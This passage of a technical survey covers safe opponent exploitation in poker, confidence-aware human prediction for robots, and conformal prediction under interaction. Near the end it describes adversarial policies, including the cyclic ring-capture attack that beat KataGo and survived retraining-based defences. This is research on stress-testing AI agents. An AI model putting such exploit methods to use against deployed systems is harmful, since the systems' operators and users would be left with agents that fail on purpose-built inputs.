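| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −22 | −45 | 78 |
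| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 41 | 0 | 56 |

The restricted response won almost three-quarters less from A60, but its losses to other opponents became small. Four of the seven restricted responses had a higher average than the near-equilibrium program, and none lost more than 45 to it.

A second test used two competition programs that nobody had modelled. A player that learned which of four restricted responses to use won more from them than the near-equilibrium program did. The same player did poorly when it chose among four plain best responses. This is better evidence than the tournament, because a real opponent is rarely one the designer has already recorded.

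### Different levels of trust within one model

A restricted Nash response uses a single value of p, as if the whole model were equally reliable. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found three problems with this when they tested it against a program similar to Orange, an aggressive poker player:

- The responses overfitted. Raising p always increased winnings against the model, but high values reduced winnings against the real program.
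- They needed a lot of data. With fewer than 100,000 recorded hands, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable.
- They depended on who the program had been playing. A million hands of the program playing itself were useless, because it never entered many situations and the model filled those gaps by assuming a call.

Their solution, the data-biased response, sets a separate level of trust for each decision point. If the record contains n observations of the opponent at a decision point, one version makes the opponent follow the model there with probability

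$$P_{\max}\,\frac{n}{n+s},$$

where P<sub>max</sub> is the most the designer will ever trust the model and s sets how slowly trust grows. With both equal to 1, trust is 0 with no data, 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine. At a decision point with no data the opponent is completely free, so the agent prepares for the worst there instead of relying on an invented default.

Another version raises trust in equal steps with each observation, reaching the maximum after ten. It did not overfit, and it could use records of the program playing itself, although records of play against the random opponent worked better. With only 100 or 1,000 hands it gained very little, but as long as the maximum trust was below 1, it was also barely more exploitable than an equilibrium policy. A version that gave full trust after one observation did overfit, so the invented default was not the only source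 of error.

Johanson and Bowling also prove that using the formula above with P<sub>max</sub> = 1 is equivalent to planning for the worst prior in a set. Each prior in the set adds at most s imaginary observations at every decision point, and the agent assumes the additions that would hurt it most. If the set contains only one prior, the agent plays a best response, and if it contains every prior, the agent plays an equilibrium policy, as with allowed sets of policies. The designer only has to limit how strongly any prior can outweigh the data, rather than choose a single prior.

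### Risking only what opponents have given away

An agent that plays an ε-safe policy can lose ε on every hand, however long the game lasts. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that in some games an agent can exploit an opponent's mistakes and still guarantee the full value of the game in expectation. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

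The method depends on gifts. An opponent gives the agent a gift by playing something that is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium policies, because that policy then earns more than v. The agent keeps a running balance k, which starts at zero. In a simple repeated game, if the agent plays policy π<sub>t</sub> in round t and the opponent takes action b<sub>t</sub>, the balance becomes

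$$k_{t+1}=k_t+U(\pi_t,b_t)-v.$$

The agent may use any policy whose exploitability is at most its current balance. No such policy can push the balance below zero, so the agent's expected total never falls below v per round. In poker, the agent cannot see what the opponent would have done with other cards, so it assumes the worst case consistent with the hand it saw.

The balance has to use expected payoffs because actual winnings include luck. Suppose an agent chooses its move by coin toss in the first round of matching pennies, then risks its point in the second round if it won and plays safely if it lost. A clever opponent takes the point back after a win, so the agent's total is 0 if it won the first round and averages −1 if it lost. Its overall average is −0.5, although it risked only what it had won.

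The rule has no effect in games without gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who always plays rock is easy to beat, but rock breaks even against the equilibrium policy of choosing at random, so the balance stays at zero and the agent never starts to exploit the opponent. McCracken and Bowling's earlier rule avoided this by adding a small allowance each round, such as β/t in round t, where β is a constant. These allowances total about 7.5β over 1,000 rounds, so they have little effect on the average payoff. Jeary and Turrini object that the safety proof holds only for an infinitely long game.

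Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms also need an exact equilibrium policy, which nobody can compute for the largest forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini replace the game's value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting policy, and guarantee that exploiting an opponent will not lower the agent's expected payoff below that worst case. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) uses a similar standard, under which adapting to an opponent must not make a player more exploitable than it already was. These standards are easier to meet, but the guarantee is weak if the starting policy is badly exploitable.

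### Risk capital in games with room for cooperation

In a zero-sum game, the agent uses its balance to take more from its opponent. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same accounting to help players cooperate. In that paper, an agent's "risk capital" is the payoff it is willing to lose.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. An agent can guarantee itself 0.25 by defecting, so cooperating with probability α puts 0.25α at risk. An agent that will risk nothing must always defect, so two such agents never cooperate.

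A small amount of risk capital can change this quickly. If the other player returns cooperation, the agent gets back more than it risked, so it can safely cooperate more often. In one simple case of the paper's proof, the highest safe probability of cooperation in each round is the sum of the previous two. An agent that starts at 1 per cent can then cooperate fully within about a dozen rounds. Playing more rounds after that does not add to the payoff it lost by starting cautiously.

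The ARCTIC algorithm acts as if the other player were an adversary with probability 1 − ε and someone who rewards cooperation with probability ε. After each round, it updates ε by adding its expected payoff minus the security value, up to a maximum of 1. With no initial risk capital, two trained copies scored 34 points each over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where constant defection earns 25 and constant cooperation earns 75. Starting with risk capital of 1 raised their scores to 45, while the score against an adversary that defected fell only from 24.82 to 24.64.

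The difference was larger in Stag Hunt, where constant cooperation earns 100. Two copies scored 27 each with no initial risk capital and 73 each with a capital of 1. The version with a capital of 1 still scored 24.60 against the adversary. A standard learning algorithm scored almost 100 with a copy of itself but only 0.13 against the adversary. These are simple games, and Roman and colleagues trained each agent only three times, but the results suggest that refusing all risk can greatly reduce an agent's score.

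ARCTIC does not protect the agent against a player who takes an unfair share. As in Chicken, the other player can keep the agent just above its security value and take most of the benefit of cooperation. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) also covers games that are not zero-sum. Its method has separate settings for how much the agent trusts its prediction and how much it is willing to lose, so a designer can be confident in a model and still allow only a small loss.

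### Checking a policy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combine restricted responses with a check on each new policy. Their method, CS-RNR, begins with an equilibrium policy and a loss budget for each hand. At set points during the match, it goes through these steps:

1. **Look for deviations.** The agent groups similar decision points and estimates how often the opponent takes each action in each group. It looks for frequencies that clearly differ from those of equilibrium play.
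2. **Build a conservative model.** The model includes only the deviations that the agent has confirmed, and makes each as small as the evidence allows. Everywhere else, it assumes equilibrium play.
3. **Compute a restricted response.** The agent solves the modified game for a chosen level of trust p, which it applies separately at each decision point.
4. **Check the worst case.** It calculates the exploitability of the complete policy in the original game. If this is within the budget, the agent may play the policy. If not, it discards the policy and tries a lower p.

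The first step uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the agent checks them. Each is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. In the main experiment, the agent monitored 30 frequencies and allowed a total false-alarm probability of 5 per cent across all of them for the whole match.

For example, suppose an equilibrium player would fold 20 per cent of the time in some group of situations, and the agent's interval for the opponent's folding rate runs from 35 to 55 per cent. The agent accepts a deviation as real only if the gap is more than 10 percentage points, so it accepts this one. It then models the opponent as folding 35 per cent of the time, because 15 points is the smallest increase that fits the interval.

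The last step searches the whole game, without using the opponent model, for the opponent that would do the most damage to this exact policy. If the largest possible loss is B, the agent's expected payoff is at least v − B against every opponent, including one that knows the policy and has been deliberately misleading the agent. The agent must then play the policy unchanged, because an adjusted policy would have a different worst case.

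A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings without affecting the limit on its expected loss. If the opponent in the rock-paper-scissors example actually always plays scissors, the agent's mixture of two-thirds paper and one-third rock loses an average of 1/3 a round, which is the worst-case loss already calculated in the check. By contrast, the method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011) relies on a set of policies that contains the opponent's true policy with high probability, so its safety depends on the set containing that policy.

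Li and Huang describe this as moving safety from the model to the policy. The exploitability of a restricted Nash response didn't depend on the model being right either, so the idea is less new than that description suggests. But Johanson and colleagues measured that exploitability in a simplified version of poker and warned that it might differ in the full game. CS-RNR measures it in the game the agent is actually playing, for every policy the agent uses.

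### Results and the cost of waiting for evidence

Li and Huang's main experiment used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. The agent played 800 hands against each of 24 scripted opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, and repeated each match ten times. Half the opponents made one or two obvious blunders, and the others deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout the game. By the last fifth of the match, the average gains over equilibrium play were:

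| Method | Gain in chips a hand | Highest exploitability of any policy played |
|---|---|---|
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | not certified |
| Mixture of best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The binary gate plays an equilibrium policy and tests a suspected weakness in the opponent on about a tenth of hands. It switches to a full best response only when its winnings confirm the weakness. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate, partly because the gate often never gathered enough evidence to switch, while its trials kept reducing its winnings.

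The mixture chose at random before each hand whether to play an equilibrium policy or a best response to the same model that CS-RNR used. It gained slightly more than CS-RNR, but its exploitability reached 13.6 times the budget. A best response can be extreme even when the model differs very little from equilibrium. For example, if an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 34 per cent of the time and the other two moves 33 per cent each, the best response is to play paper every time.

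The restricted response with fixed p did almost as well as CS-RNR and also stayed within the budget, so most of the gain seems to come from the restricted responses rather than from adjusting p. The check guarantees that the policy stays within its budget, which a fixed p cannot do. On a smaller set of opponents, fixing p at 0.7 gave an exploitability of 0.248, well over the budget.

Li and Huang also tested CS-RNR against three kinds of adaptive opponent. One calculated the most damaging reply to the agent's current policy, another faked a weakness and then punished the agent for exploiting it, and a third played an equilibrium policy for 400 hands before deviating. Over 36,000 hands in Leduc, a larger version of Leduc, and Liar's Dice, the agent's expected loss never exceeded the certified limit by more than the allowed numerical tolerance of 0.005 chips a hand. In Leduc, an agent using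 the same model without a budget lost 1.25 chips a hand to the opponent that faked a weakness, compared with 0.009 under CS-RNR.

The theorem implies that a correctly calculated limit will hold, so the 36,000 hands mainly test whether the software works correctly. They provide little evidence of how much CS-RNR would gain against realistic opponents. Against twelve Liar's Dice players produced by a training algorithm instead of a script, it gained only 0.0065 chips a hand, though this was still more than the other methods gained.

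Gains are often small because slight deviations take a long time to confirm. If the opponent takes an action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, the agent needs about 1,000 observations to be sure, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 for each group of situations. When Li and Huang extended the matches, CS-RNR found something to exploit in 1 of the 12 subtle opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. The agent can also miss large mistakes if they occur in rare situations. In the larger Leduc game, CS-RNR gained nothing in 800 hands from three opponents whose mistakes were worth at least 1.3 chips a hand.

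### Where the loss limit applies

CS-RNR requires exact rules and payoffs, and a game small enough to search completely. In Leduc, the check takes about 3 milliseconds, far less than the 6.6 seconds needed to compute the policy. But Leduc has only 288 distinguishable decision situations, while two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. A designer could use an approximate check in a larger game, but only if it never underestimated the worst loss. Li and Huang leave this to future work.

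The proof also assumes two players with exactly opposed interests. In such a game, an equilibrium policy is a safe starting point because it guarantees the value of the game. In other games, Ganzfried (2022) points out in *Safe Equilibrium*, an agent that follows a Nash equilibrium may earn an extremely low payoff if the others are irrational or follow a different equilibrium. A driver and an automated car both want to avoid a crash, so the car cannot rely on the guarantee that holds in poker.

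Finally, the limit applies to the expected loss, and actual losses can be much higher. With a budget of 0.15, the agent's expected loss over 800 hands can reach 120 chips, and bad luck can add to this. Like a floor on average payoff, the limit also doesn't rule out a large loss in a single hand, which in Leduc can be 13 chips.

### Predicting how people move

Robots that move among people also have to decide how far to trust a model. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a small quadcopter sharing a room with a walking person. The quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 metres per second and the person walks at about 1 metre per second, so the quadcopter cannot outrun someone who comes towards it. If it had to allow for every movement the person could make, it might not be able to operate in the room at all.

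The robot assumes that the person is heading for a known goal and usually takes actions that lead there efficiently. If Q(x, u) is the value to the person of taking action u from position x, the probability of each action is proportional to

$$e^{\beta Q(x,u)}.$$

A high β means the person nearly always takes the best route, while β = 0 means all actions are equally likely. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's current movement, whereas other researchers usually treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. Someone who steps around spilled coffee is acting rationally, but the robot's model will explain the movement poorly if it doesn't include the spill.

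The robot keeps probabilities for about ten values of β and updates them after each observed movement. A simpler version has two values of β, 5 and 0.1, and three possible movements. The person values walking straight ahead at 0 and stepping to either side at −1. If the robot gives β = 5 a probability of 90 per cent, it predicts a 92 per cent chance that the person will continue straight ahead. After one sidestep, the probability of β = 5 falls to 16 per cent and the predicted chance of walking straight ahead falls to 45 per cent. The predicted positions spread out, and the robot leaves more room.

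The robot gradually gives less weight to old observations, so its confidence in its model of the person can recover when the person becomes predictable again. It looks for an efficient route on which the predicted probability of a collision is at most 1 per cent. A separate worst-case calculation allows for the difference between the planned route and the robot's actual flight.

This method reacts to a bad model much faster than relearning the person's goals would, but its safety guarantee is weaker than CS-RNR's. The robot calculates the collision probability from the same human model, so if the model is wrong, the true probability may exceed the 1 per cent limit. Lowering β makes the predictions more random but does not prepare the robot for the worst case. Even at β = 0, the model gives little probability to a person who walks steadily towards the robot, and none to one who runs at twice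 the assumed speed. Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person does not react to the robot. They argue that this is cautious if people tend to avoid the robot, but it would not be cautious with a curious child who follows it.

Later work has mainly made these predictions faster and more detailed. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) calculate in advance where the person could go at each level of confidence, so the robot can look up the right region as its confidence changes. They tested this in driving scenarios with a neural network as the prediction model.

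Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that slow predictions had limited robots in earlier demonstrations to moving slowly among at most two people. Their method simulates many possible paths at once on a graphics processor. It makes 125 predictions per second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. They used it to guide a real robot among several people. The robot also estimates each person's goal and β together, so it can recognise that someone is walking predictably towards a different goal.

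Faster updates give the robot more time to react to a surprise, but the predictions still assume a fixed list of goals and values of β. One planner that Lu and colleagues describe adds a large penalty when the predicted collision probability at any moment reaches 10 per cent, which is looser than a limit of 1 per cent for the whole route. Another approach, conformal prediction, sets the safety margin from measured prediction errors. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) updates that margin by simulating how people would react to the robot's latest plan.

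## Assumptions taken from recorded behaviour and from training partners

Some crowd-navigation robots set their safety margins using conformal prediction, which relies on a record of past prediction errors instead of a trusted model of how people move. Its guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but only if the people the robot meets next behave like those in the record. Programs that learn by playing copies of themselves depend on a similar assumption, although their designers rarely state it.

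### A region from 99 errors

Suppose a robot has predicted the paths of 99 pedestrians and measured how far off each prediction was. Conformal prediction uses these errors to set a region around the robot's next prediction that will contain the real path with a probability of at least 95 per cent. It sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest. If that is 0.6 metres, the region is everything within 0.6 metres of the predicted path.

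The proof is a matter of counting. The next pedestrian brings the number of errors to 100. Suppose these errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. The new error then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. It falls outside the region only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5 per cent. With N recorded errors and a tolerated failure probability of α, the robot uses the error with rank

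$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 95 per cent coverage, the robot needs at least 19 recordings. With fewer, this rank is larger than N, and only an unlimited region carries the guarantee.

Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable. The proof needs no other assumption about the errors or the predictor, and a bad predictor only makes the region larger.

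The 95 per cent is an average over possible sets of recordings as well as over pedestrians. About 1 in 20 sets of 99 recordings will give a region that covers less than 91 per cent of new cases. Many robotics papers therefore use a slightly higher rank and state two probabilities, the coverage and the confidence that a set of recordings will give a region with at least that coverage. With 1,000 recordings, 90 per cent coverage and 95 per cent confidence, one common formula takes the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st.

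### Planning around the region

A robot needs a region that holds for the whole journey. If it calculated a separate 95 per cent region for each of 50 moments, and the errors at different moments were independent, all 50 regions would hold only about 8 per cent of the time. The usual solution is to record only the largest error along each path, which gives a tube of constant radius around the predicted path. This tube contains the entire real path with at least 95 per cent probability.

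Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.8 metres from a person and the tube has a radius of 0.6 metres. The robot plans a route that stays at least 1.4 metres from the person's predicted position. If the person stays inside the tube, the real distance never falls below 0.8 metres. If such a route exists, the journey is therefore safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

The tube is an allowed set estimated from data. The robot prepares for the worst path inside the tube, and the real path lies outside it with probability at most α. Lars Lindemann and colleagues proposed this kind of planner in 2023 for surroundings that do not react to the robot.

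### How the robot's own plan undoes the guarantee

People react to robots. Suppose the robot made its recordings while keeping two metres away from everyone, and most people walked straight on. If it now passes people at 1.4 metres, and some of them stop or step aside, their paths will differ from the predictions by more than the recorded paths did. The new errors are therefore not exchangeable with the old ones.

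New recordings do not immediately solve the problem, because they change the tube's radius, which changes the robot's plan, which changes how people react. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

The total variation bound on wrong assumptions also applies to coverage. If the recorded errors come from a distribution P and the new error from Q, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that coverage changes by at most the distance between them:

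$$\Pr(\text{new case in region})\ge 1-\alpha-D(P,Q).$$

A 95 per cent region still covers at least 85 per cent of new cases if the distance is 0.1. At a distance of 0.95 or more, the bound guarantees nothing.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general bound, in which the designer can give recordings different weights. The loss of coverage is at most

$$\sum_i w_i\,D\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big).$$

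Here Z is the sequence of recorded cases followed by the new one, Z<sup>i</sup> is the same sequence with recording i and the new case swapped, R lists the prediction errors, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of recording i. A designer who thinks people's habits are drifting can give recent recordings more weight. Because the bound compares errors, a change in behaviour that does not affect the errors does not weaken the guarantee.

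Total variation distance still counts harmless differences, such as when the recorded errors are rounded to the nearest centimetre and the new ones are not. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities that an error is below each threshold. In one of its examples, the total variation bound gives no guarantee, while the new bound gives a region whose coverage is at least 90 per cent in the limit as the number of recordings grows.

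Both bounds depend on the size of the shift, which nobody can determine without some prior knowledge, as Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift*. They study shifts with outside causes, such as changes in traffic density. Their robot measures a visible sign of current conditions, generates artificial prediction errors to match, and enlarges the region to allow for the generator's mistakes. On a simulated road with two other vehicles, the enlarged regions met the 90 per cent coverage target in all ten test environments, with almost no safety violations. But the size of the enlargement still depends on data about the new conditions or similar ones. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by reactions to the robot for future work.

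Other methods adjust the region as the robot moves. *CoCoNav* (2026) does this in crowds and limits the long-run share of predictions that miss. Like a floor on average payoff, a 10 per cent limit still allows bad runs, such as 100 misses in a row in a crowded doorway followed by 900 correct predictions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead starts from a policy already known to be safe and reweights old data to match a new policy. Finding the weights requires knowing how the change of policy alters the data, which is hard to calculate when there are many variables.

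### Adding a margin for reactions

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume a limit on how strongly people react. If the robot changes its control inputs by at most some amount, nobody's path may shift by more than β times that amount. The robot then improves its plan in episodes:

1. It starts with a radius so large that the first plan is known to be safe.
2. It carries out the plan many times and calculates q, the radius that would have been large enough for these recordings.
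3. It looks for a new plan with a radius of at least q plus β times the change in its control inputs.
4. It carries out the new plan, makes fresh recordings and repeats the process.

The third step is circular, because the new plan depends on the radius and the radius depends on the new plan. The robot can search for a radius that works. Alternatively, the designer can assume that the plan changes by at most L for each unit of change in the radius. If κ = βL is below 1, a simple formula then gives the new radius. When the recordings show that the old radius r was larger than necessary, the formula is

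$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

In one of the paper's simulations, a quadcopter flies among five others, with an initial radius of 8 metres and κ set to 0.6. The first recordings gave a q of 1.31 metres, so the new radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or about 3.82 metres. Under the assumption, this reduction of 4.18 metres can add at most 0.6 × 4.18, or about 2.51 metres, to the errors. Adding that to 1.31 gives 3.82 metres, which equals the new radius.

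The theorem applies to every episode, including those before the radius settles. If the planner can find a route, then with confidence 1 − δ in the recordings, the next plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α. But the confidence applies to each update separately. At the 95 per cent confidence used in the simulations, the chance that 20 successive updates all have the promised coverage could be as low as 36 per cent.

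Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that deliberately ignored this reaction. The radius shrank and settled at about 0.78, and coverage, meaning how often the pedestrian stayed inside the tube, remained at the 90 per cent target. A version that made new recordings in every episode but added no margin for reactions had coverage near zero in the early episodes. A pedestrian who leaves the tube by backing away from the car is in no danger, so collisions can be rarer than departures from the tube.

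In the quadcopter test, the radius fell to about 1 metre, with coverage above 90 per cent and no collisions. The simpler methods had no collisions either, because the other quadcopters had all learned to avoid collisions. The test therefore shows that the robot could safely fly closer to the others, but it provides little evidence that the margin prevents crashes. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3, so it doesn't explain why the radius settled in this test.

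*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to feedback controllers, again with an offset for the shift that each policy change causes.

### Recalibrating until the regions stop changing

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) have the robot record behaviour, calculate new regions from the recordings and plan with those regions, repeating these steps until the regions hardly change. At that point the robot's plan matches the behaviour it has recorded, so the usual guarantee applies without a margin for reactions.

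The proof that this process settles assumes reactions weaken with each round. Binny and Dixit multiply two sensitivities: how much the regions change when people's behaviour changes, and how much behaviour changes when the regions change. If the product is below 1, each round brings the regions closer to a single fixed point.

For example, suppose that planning with radius q leads to behaviour for which the correct radius is 0.4 + 0.5q. Starting from 2 metres, the radius goes to 1.4, 1.1 and 0.95, and approaches 0.8. If 0.5 were replaced by 1.2, the radius would grow without limit. It could also swing back and forth in ever larger steps if a larger radius made people so much more predictable that the next radius was far too small. Binny and Dixit reduce such swings by averaging the new radius with the old one, but this doesn't help when the radius grows without limit.

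The guarantee applies only at the fixed point, and collisions can increase before the system reaches it. In a test with two simulated vehicles, the collision rate was 42.5 per cent before the robot used any regions, 0 after the first recalibration, 6.5 per cent after the second, and 2.5 and 0.5 per cent after the next two.

Binny and Dixit compared four methods, two of them their own. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used regions and the other's position was supposed to fall outside them at most 15 per cent of the time. In the three-vehicle test, every vehicle used regions and the limit was 10 per cent. A run counts as successful if the robot reaches its goal within 30 seconds and nobody collides. All figures are percentages:

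| Method | Two vehicles: collisions | Outside region | Success | Three vehicles: collisions | Outside region | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | 43.0 | – | 57.0 | 35.2 | – | 24.5 |
| Calibrated once | 0.0 | 0.3 | 90.5 | 2.3 | 40.4 | 88.5 |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 0.5 | 12.4 | 96.5 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 87.5 |
| Recalibrated, with predictor retrained | 1.5 | 4.1 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 97.0 |

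Calibrating once made the robot too cautious in the first test, where it sometimes got stuck. In the second test it made the robot too confident, and positions fell outside the regions four times as often as allowed. A designer therefore can't assume that other players' reactions will make calibration on old recordings err on the side of caution. With two vehicles, repeated calibration improved the success rate but not the collision rate, although the collision rates of 0 and 1.5 per cent differ by only three runs out of 200.

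With three vehicles, the version that did not retrain its predictor slightly exceeded the 10 per cent limit. When Binny and Dixit let it continue after it had met the stopping rule, its regions began to change again. They concluded that its fixed point was unstable, so a round or two without change is weak evidence that the regions have settled. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the guarantee in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* also applies only after convergence, which may not happen.

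### A team that calibrates itself

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach with a margin for reactions so that it covers teams of robots that communicate only with their neighbours. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore produces one score per mission for each class of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones. If the designer allows one of five robots to exceed its margin, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. The robots calculate these scores and the resulting margins by exchanging messages. If they stop the calculation early, the margin is too large rather than too small.

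The assumption about reactions is that a class's score rises by at most κ times any change in the team's margins, with a separate κ for each class. The proof also requires independent, similar missions and initial margins known to be safe. Under these conditions, each class meets its coverage target on the next mission with the stated confidence. If no new margins satisfy the inequality, the team returns to the initial ones.

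The designer controls every robot in the team and so can sometimes derive κ from the robots' software. Cherenson and Panagou did this for six simulated drones carrying a load together and got 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. In simulated pairs of missions, the scores never rose faster than these values. The final margins covered the errors of all the light drones in 99.9 per cent of missions and of all the heavy ones in 96.1 per cent, against a target of 90 per cent.

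They also tested the method on a formation moving around obstacles and on a team tracking a target, using values of κ between 1.6 and 11.6 that they did not derive. Coverage stayed above 90 per cent in both tests. In the formation test, setting κ to zero lowered coverage below the target level and led to more collisions with obstacles after the first update. Letting each robot adjust its margin while ignoring changes in the others' margins also lowered the drones' coverage below the target level.

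These results cover teams in which the designer chose every member's software. Designers can rarely inspect strangers' software, and nobody can derive κ for a pedestrian this way.

### When reactions are stronger than assumed

All three repairs depend on an assumption about how much other players change in response to the agent, instead of one about what they do. In the quadcopter example, if the true value of κ had been 0.8 instead of 0.6, the errors could have risen to 1.31 + 0.8 × 4.18, or about 4.65 metres, when the radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82. That is 0.83 metres more than the radius allowed for.

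A small mistake of this kind can greatly reduce coverage. If most of the recorded errors were just below q and all of them rose by slightly more than the margin, nearly every new case would fall outside the region. Coverage was in fact near zero in the car and pedestrian test for the version that added no margin. Overestimating κ is safer but slows progress. At κ = 9.4, the value for ground vehicles in the formation test, a class can remove less than a tenth of its unneeded margin at each update.

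Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for β, but it grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Over 50 steps, one factor in the formula is 50 if a small difference in a person's position stays the same, but about 1,164 if the difference can grow by 10 per cent at each step. They therefore suggest estimating the sensitivity from the largest reactions seen in trials. If the trials cover the possible plans densely enough, this lowers the stated confidence only slightly. But the estimate can miss a strong reaction to a plan that nobody tried.

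Some reactions have no useful limit. Suppose a pedestrian crosses when a car approaches at less than 20 kilometres an hour and waits when it is faster. Increasing the car's speed from 19.9 to 20.1 then changes the pedestrian's path by several metres, which violates the proof's requirement that small changes in the robot's behaviour have proportionally small effects. People's reactions may also change while the robot's plan stays the same, for instance when regular pedestrians learn that the robot always stops for them.

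*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies regions that must be valid once predictions and behaviour have settled into equilibrium. It proves that if the sensitivity of behaviour to the predictions is 1 or more, any method that uses a finite amount of data and no further knowledge will, in some environment, either miss its coverage target or return a region that includes every possibility. This doesn't contradict Cherenson and Panagou's guarantee with larger values of κ, because their team starts with extra information, a margin already known to be safe. Their guarantee therefore depends on how good the designer's reasons are for believing that the margin is safe.

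More encouragingly, the same paper shows that if training brings a predictor within a distance ε of equilibrium, calibrating it on fresh data gives the intended coverage, less the usual sampling error and a loss of order Lε, where L is the sensitivity. A designer can therefore let behaviour settle first and calibrate afterwards, but the other players still have to interact with the system in the meantime.

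### Training partners as an unwritten assumption

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, often including earlier versions. These training partners amount to an unstated assumption about other players' policies. The program learns to do well against the policies that self-play produced, and its training results provide no direct evidence of how well it would do against any others.

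Cars trained together could learn, for instance, that whichever car arrives from the left goes first. They would never collide with one another, so they would get a perfect score when tested with copies of themselves. But a human driver who doesn't know this convention could hit one of them.

Self-play is better justified in two-player zero-sum games, where an exact equilibrium would protect the program against every opponent. But real training stops before reaching an exact equilibrium, so an opponent may still find weaknesses in positions that never came up in self-play.

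The best-known example is KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program that researchers trained solely to beat it. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), this attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even though amateur human players could easily beat the attacker. It won by provoking serious blunders. In its most effective attack, KataGo forms a ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker surrounds and captures.

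*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that this cyclic attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. This suggests that programs with different training can share a weakness, so testing one against another might not reveal it.

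### Defences that KataGo's developers tried

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. Like the protection sets that Anderson and colleagues used, this covers only the attacks on the list. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result by training new attackers against the improved versions:

- Against a version from December 2023, a new cyclic attacker won 65 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.
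- In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attacker and another new one to the training data.
- Against a version from May 2024, yet another cyclic attacker won 56 per cent of games, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.

The lower win rates suggest that the extra training made attacks harder to find. But if both players take each colour equally often, an equilibrium policy would lose no more than half of its games on average against any opponent. The program is therefore still exploitable, because an attacker wins 56 per cent of games against it, and a better attacker might win more.

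The same paper also tested repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of neural network as defences, but new attackers beat both. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the cyclic one, in positions that humans find easy to handle. A defender who knows the general kind of weakness may therefore still fail to remove it by training on examples.

These win rates are from 2024 and apply only to the versions tested, so a 2026 version of KataGo may or may not have the same weakness. A high score against the old attackers wouldn't show that the weakness is gone. Testing for it requires training a new attacker against the current version, and even a failed attack gives only limited reassurance, because a longer search might succeed.

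### Preparing for gaps in the data

A designer who has records of a particular opponent can train against a model of that opponent instead of using self-play. The model may be wrong where the records have gaps, as can happen in poker.

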